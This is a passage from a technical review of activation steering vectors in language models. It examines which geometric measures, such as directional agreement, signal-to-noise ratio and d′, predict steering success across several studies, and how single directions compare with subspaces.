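At those layers in UniAR, the text and image vectors had a cosine of 0.60 for colour, 0.47 for emotion, 0.31 for age, 0.20 for cleanness and 0.14 for chaos. Cosines between random vectors would have a standard deviation of 0.016, so even 0.14 is far above chance. The cosines for size, distance and left–right were close to zero.

More similar vectors transferred somewhat better overall, with a rank correlation of 0.38 across all three models, but the results for individual models are less consistent. The table shows how the cosine correlates with the transferred vector's success and with recovery, which is that success divided by the success of the same-modality vector.

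| Model and direction | With recovery | With the vector's own success |
|---|---|---|
| UniAR, text to images | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| UniAR, images to text | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Emu3.5, text to images | −0.27 | 0.42 |
| Emu3.5, images to text | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Liquid, text to images | −0.12 | 0.32 |
| Liquid, images to text | 0.69 | 0.35 |

Only the first row shows a strong relationship on both measures. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, the correlations for image vectors on text shrink or vanish without the division, so they may partly reflect how well the text vectors worked. Each correlation also uses 21 points, from seven concepts at three depths. The three points for one concept are hardly independent, so the evidence is weaker than it would be with 21 independent points.

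A high cosine isn't necessary for transfer either. The image and text vectors for near and far had a cosine of only 0.03 in UniAR's middle layers, but the image vector recovered 96% of the text vector's effect on text.

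## Which geometric measurements predict steering success

Steering that works on average can still fail on a particular input. In 2024, Tan and colleagues found that some behaviours hardly responded to steering with a difference-of-means vector, and that on many inputs the vector pushed the model away from the intended behaviour. Researchers have since tried to predict which concepts will respond by measuring the activations before steering.

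### Reversed effects on single inputs

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how often steering backfires in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They used 36 sets of two-choice questions, each about one behaviour, such as a personality trait or political attitude. One answer to each question matches the behaviour and the other doesn't. They computed the steering vector as the difference of means at layer 13 from 250 questions. On 500 other questions, they compared the log-odds of the matching answer with and without the vector.

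Steering raised the log-odds on average but lowered them for about a third of the questions. The share of reversed effects ranged from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst. If the effects follow a bell curve, the average effect is only 0.43 standard deviations above zero when a third are reversed. It is 1.9 standard deviations above zero when 3% are reversed, and zero when 50% are.

The wording of the training prompts made little difference to these results. Braun and colleagues tried seven prompt types, made from different combinations of a prefilled answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. For the same behaviour, vectors from different prompt types had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Yet every type had a positive effect on average, none was clearly best, and a behaviour that responded well to one type usually responded well to the others. Sampling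 error wasn't the problem either, because vectors computed from different samples of 200 to 500 questions were almost identical, with cosines above 0.99.

### Directional agreement and separation

Braun and colleagues found two measurements that distinguish the steerable datasets from the rest. For question i, let $d_i$ be the activation with the matching answer minus the activation with the other answer. The steering vector v is the average of these differences, and directional agreement is their average cosine with v:

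$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(d_i, v)$$

Datasets with the same average can differ widely in agreement. In the film review example, we can pair "Loved it" with "Hated it" and "A fine evening" with "A dull evening". The table compares these pairs with two made-up datasets.

| Dataset | Differences | Average | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | (3, 5, −2) and (3, 3, 2) | (3, 4, 0) | 0.92 |
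| Scattered | (3, 4, 12) and (3, 4, −12) | (3, 4, 0) | 0.38 |
| Opposed | (9, 12, 0) and (−3, −4, 0) | (3, 4, 0) | 0 |

The other measurement, the discriminability index d′, is calculated along the difference-of-means line, which runs through the two class averages. It is the distance between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation within the classes (the square root of their average variance). The Fisher discriminant finds the direction that maximises this ratio. The film reviews have average scores of 5 and 0 and a within-class standard deviation of 1.08, so d′ is 5/1.08, or about 4.6. Scatter perpendicular to the line lowers agreement but does not change d′.

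Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement and higher d′ were each associated with larger average effects and fewer reversals. The two measurements also correlated with each other. The classes formed tight, separate groups along the line in the most steerable datasets and overlapped in the least steerable ones.

In a longer study of the same datasets, Braun argues that steering is unreliable because it uses a single straight vector for concepts that the model often represents non-linearly. Low agreement and low d′ fit that explanation, but they would also occur if a concept were linear and the activations varied a lot for unrelated reasons. Braun illustrates such a case with two classes that overlap along the difference-of-means line but separate fairly well along another direction, as in the two-number example of unequal variance.

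Some of the disagreement probably comes from the question format. If the matching answer is (A) in one question and (B) in the next, the difference between the two letters has opposite signs in the two pairs, so it cancels in the average but lowers agreement.

### A test across six models

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) repeated the test on six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 38 datasets (26 on personas, 5 on truthfulness and 7 on safety). They computed the steering vector v and the measurements on half of each dataset and tested steering on the other half. They added λv for a range of multipliers λ and defined steerability as the slope of the average log-odds against λ.

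Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|v\|^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_+ + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_-}$$

where the denominator is the total variance within the two classes. They also tested manifold capacity, which is high if a few random dimensions suffice to separate the classes, and intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent ways the differences vary.

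| Measurement | Correlation with steerability, six models | Controlling for dataset | Controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Steerability and SNR might both be higher at certain layers, which would make them correlate even if SNR carried no information about the concept. To control for this, Bhattarai and Alhanai subtracted each layer's average from both quantities, and SNR still predicted which datasets steer best at a given layer. In a separate analysis, they subtracted each dataset's average instead, and SNR still predicted which layers work best for a given dataset. However, they counted every combination of dataset and layer as one observation. Neighbouring layers give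 similar values, so there are fewer independent cases than observations.

SNR and directional agreement are almost the same measurement. If the two activations in a pair varied independently, the squared length of a difference would average ‖v‖² plus the denominator of the SNR, so

$$\text{agreement} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\text{SNR}}{1+\text{SNR}}}$$

An SNR of 1 then corresponds to an agreement of 0.71, and an SNR of 0.1 corresponds to an agreement of 0.30. Real pairs share a question, which removes some of the scatter, but it is still unsurprising that the two measurements perform similarly.

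Part of the correlation may come from the vector's length. A longer v pushes activations further at the same λ, and ‖v‖² is the numerator of the SNR. On the persona datasets, SNR predicted steerability better than ‖v‖² alone in five of the six models, so raw length doesn't explain the whole correlation. But SNR measures the length of the push relative to the natural scatter of activations, and later layers may respond to this relative length. Testing all vectors at the same length relative to this scatter would show how much of the correlation is due to direction.

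Bhattarai and Alhanai propose that SNR works because it indicates how closely v matches the true concept direction. They built artificial activations with a known concept direction, and SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between v and that direction. This follows almost entirely from the arithmetic of sampling error. With n pairs,

$$\cos^2 \approx 1 - \frac{1}{n\cdot\text{SNR}}$$

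and n was 400 in every run. But sampling error hardly affected the vectors of Braun and colleagues, so it can't explain why some of their behaviours steered badly. The artificial data also contained no confounders, such as a topic imbalance between the classes, which can raise the SNR while turning v away from the concept.

### Evidence against separation as a predictor

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found no relationship between separation and steering success. Bas and Novak steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, punctuation habits, and imitations of pirates and famous scientists, and had a judge model score the answers. The correlation between separation and the trait score was −0.045. With 50 behaviours, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, which excludes correlations as strong as those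 above.

They measured separation, though, as the raw difference between positive and negative examples, not as d′, which divides that difference by the spread. They describe it in one place as a difference between activations and in another as a difference between judged trait scores. They also measured success by the trait score rather than by how much steering raised it, so a behaviour that the model already shows counts as a success even if the vector does nothing.

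Bas and Novak also found that steering improved as they added training examples, even though the distance between the averages shrank. Sampling error adds to the squared length of an estimated difference by an amount inversely proportional to the number of examples, so a vector from few examples is longer partly because it is noisier. Raw distance may therefore predict steering poorly even if distance relative to the spread predicts it well. But Bas and Novak judged free-form answers, whereas the studies with strong correlations used two-choice questions. Nobody has tested SNR and d′ on Bas and Novak's 50 behaviours.

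A concept can also be easy to read at a layer where steering does nothing. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* instead tests whether the concept can be read with the model's own output step, the unembedding. It applies the unembedding to an activation from an earlier layer and counts how often the correct next word gets the highest score. In five models, the best accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect across 24 concepts, each with two possible answers.

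At layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, a small trained network recovered more than 70% of the answers in each of five kinds of task, such as arithmetic and capital cities. The unembedding recovered none, and steering around the middle of the model had little or no effect. The paper concludes that layer 15 held the answers in a non-linear form. The comparison doesn't show this, because a linear probe with its own weights might also have recovered them.

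This predictor applies to a narrow range of tasks. The 24 concepts had a consistent prompt format, two possible answers each and groups of similar size. Across the five kinds of task, which differ in all three respects, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant.

### Using agreement to choose a layer

Braun and colleagues steered at one fixed layer, as did Bas and Novak, so some of the failures they saw may come from a bad choice of layer. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that a useful vector often exists but takes a lot of computation to find. They treat steering as a search over layers and strengths, in which every trial requires generating and judging new text.

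They computed directional agreement at every layer as the average cosine between all pairs of differences, using activations from the last token of the prompt. Then they restricted a standard search algorithm to the 15 layers with the highest agreement. Across 20 concepts and three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of a run's best score fell from 13.7 to 8.2.

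Agreement seems to identify useful layers, because using it to narrow the search changed the best score by only 0.16 points out of 100 on average. In Llama-3.3-70B, leaving out 65 of the 80 layers raised the best score by 0.8 points. The saved trials are weaker evidence, since searching fewer layers would save trials even if someone picked the layers at random. The restriction noticeably hurt 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points. In most of these, agreement at the end of the prompt and agreement during the response peaked at different layers, which one can check before steering.

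Robertson and colleagues also distinguish two sources of disagreement. For each concept, they applied five pairs of contrasting instructions to 100 questions. The five pairs may give different directions for the same question, or they may give similar directions for each question while the direction changes from one question to the next. They define granularity as the average cosine within a question divided by the average cosine over all pairs of differences. If both averages are 0.4, granularity is 1 and the disagreement comes from the instructions. If the average is 0.8 within a question and 0.4 overall, granularity is 2 and the concept's direction depends on the question.

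Concepts with higher granularity needed more trials (r = 0.44) and reached lower best scores (r = −0.46). Granularity accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the best score. The lower scores also limit the claim about how much searching these concepts need, because even a long search found only a mediocre vector for them.

Variation in the length of the difference vectors seems easier to correct for than variation in their direction. Rescaling each one to length 1 before averaging keeps a few very long ones from dominating the steering vector. This and similar corrections helped mainly where granularity was low. Results stayed poor where the direction changed from question to question, however the researchers built the steering vector.

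### From datasets to single inputs

A correlation across datasets doesn't show that high agreement causes steering to work. The film reviews and the two made-up datasets above all give the vector (3, 4, 0), and adding it has the same effect on a new input whichever dataset it came from, so agreement can only be a sign of something else, such as how consistently the model uses the concept. Bhattarai and Alhanai caution that an unknown third factor could drive both separation and steerability. A direct test would be to remove the most discordant pairs from a dataset and see whether the new vector steers better at the same length.

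A measurement can also rank datasets well without predicting how steering will affect a single input. Agreement and SNR give one number per dataset, so they can suggest how many questions will shift in the wrong direction but not which ones. With 500 test questions, the standard error of the average effect is only 4.5% of the standard deviation between questions. Researchers can rank the averages reliably even when a third of the individual effects have the wrong sign.

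Predicting whether a single steered answer will succeed requires information about the input. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.4 million steered answers with three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many steering strengths. A judge model sorted the answers into successes, answers without the concept and answers that no longer addressed the prompt coherently. Averaged over all strengths, steering with the difference of means succeeded in only 16% to 22% of cases. The best strength varied greatly between concepts and somewhat less between prompts.

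Fan and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict the outcome from the first few tokens of an answer. For each token, they ran the model with and without the vector and compared the activations at several layers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the classifier scored about 0.8 for new combinations of familiar concepts and prompts, and about 0.72 for concepts it had never seen. It identified excessive steering most accurately, and its most common error was labelling successful steering as too weak.

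The direction in which activations moved contributed more to these predictions than the distance. At the steered layer, the change is always αs, so any difference in its direction must arise in later layers. These differences became largely predictable within a few tokens, although the cylindrical hypothesis attributes them to an unpredictable mixture of overlapping concepts. Making the predictions requires steering the model briefly first, so they aren't purely geometric. Using them to choose the 20 most promising strengths for each prompt achieved about 98% of the success of trying all 45, with about 11% as many generated tokens.

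### How much of an effective change one direction captures

Another way to judge a single direction is to compare it with a method that isn't restricted to one. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) trains small additions to a model's attention matrices, so the resulting change in activations depends on the text. For each of Fan and colleagues' 150 concepts, the paper averages this change over prompts and computes its cosine similarity with the difference-of-means direction, in six models. The cosines were highest for concepts that affect the whole output, such as its language or format, and lowest for concepts such as developing a discussion or framing an argument.

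If the cosine between the difference of means and the average change is 0.7, the difference of means captures about half of the average change's squared length. A low cosine may only mean that a different fixed vector would be better, since the average change is itself a fixed vector. The cosine can also be high when the changes vary a lot between prompts. If the changes on two prompts are (1, 3) and (1, −3), their average is (1, 0). The vector (1, 0) has a cosine of 1 with that average but captures only 10% of the squared length of either change.

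The cosines don't seem to predict success either. In Fan and colleagues' tests, steering with the difference of means succeeded in 9% to 12% of cases for formatting and other surface features, and in 21% to 30% for discourse-level behaviours such as asking a clarifying question. Jafari and colleagues found roughly the opposite order, although the two studies group the concepts differently and share only some models.

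In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) study concepts with many values: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. They compare single directions with subspaces of up to 16 dimensions. For each method, they draw random points p from the direction or subspace and replace an activation h with the blend (1 − α)h + αp. A judge model scores how well the output expresses the concept, how fluent it is, whether it follows the instruction and how many different values appear. The table gives average scores for Gemma-3-1B on a scale from 0 to 2.

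| Points drawn from | Concept | Fluency | Diversity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction (difference of means) | 0.63 | 1.33 | 1.42 | 1.04 |
| A round cloud centred on the concept's mean | 1.12 | 1.80 | 1.53 | 1.39 |
| A subspace centred on the concept's mean | 1.64 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.59 |

Appapogu and colleagues conclude that a single direction doesn't capture such concepts well. But the single direction did nearly as well as the subspace on diversity, where having only one dimension should matter most. Its main failure was not bringing up the concept at all. The sampling can explain much of this, because the points on the single direction are centred on zero, so about half of them lie on the side away from the concept.

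The better methods also rely on a fixed vector. Write the activation as h = μ + z, where μ is the mean over all inputs, and the concept's mean as μ + c. Blending the two gives

$$(1-\alpha)(\mu+z)+\alpha(\mu+c) = \mu+(1-\alpha)z+\alpha c$$

This is additive steering with c, a difference of means, but it also weakens whatever is specific to the input. In Gemma-3-1B, random points around the concept's mean closed almost two thirds of the gap between the single direction and the subspace. They did much worse in the other three models, where the choice of subspace mattered more. The centred methods' scores rose only slightly, if at all, between one dimension and 16.

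Appapogu and colleagues didn't use ordinary additive steering for the single direction because its outputs often repeated the same few animals or countries. So a fixed vector may be enough to make a model talk about animals but not to make it cover the whole range of them. Neither study reports how often one direction captures most of an effective change, and their designs don't allow a reliable estimate.

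The benchmark also tested a curve through the averages of all the values, but only for days of the week. The table gives overall scores for the three larger models.

| Method | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction (difference of means) | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Centred subspace (differences of means) | 1.76 | 1.81 | 1.71 |
| Curve through all seven days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
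| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

Steering along the curve worked clearly better than steering within the flat subspace in Gemma, slightly better in Qwen, and no better in Llama. Asking the model to mention a day worked better than every form of steering in two of the three models.
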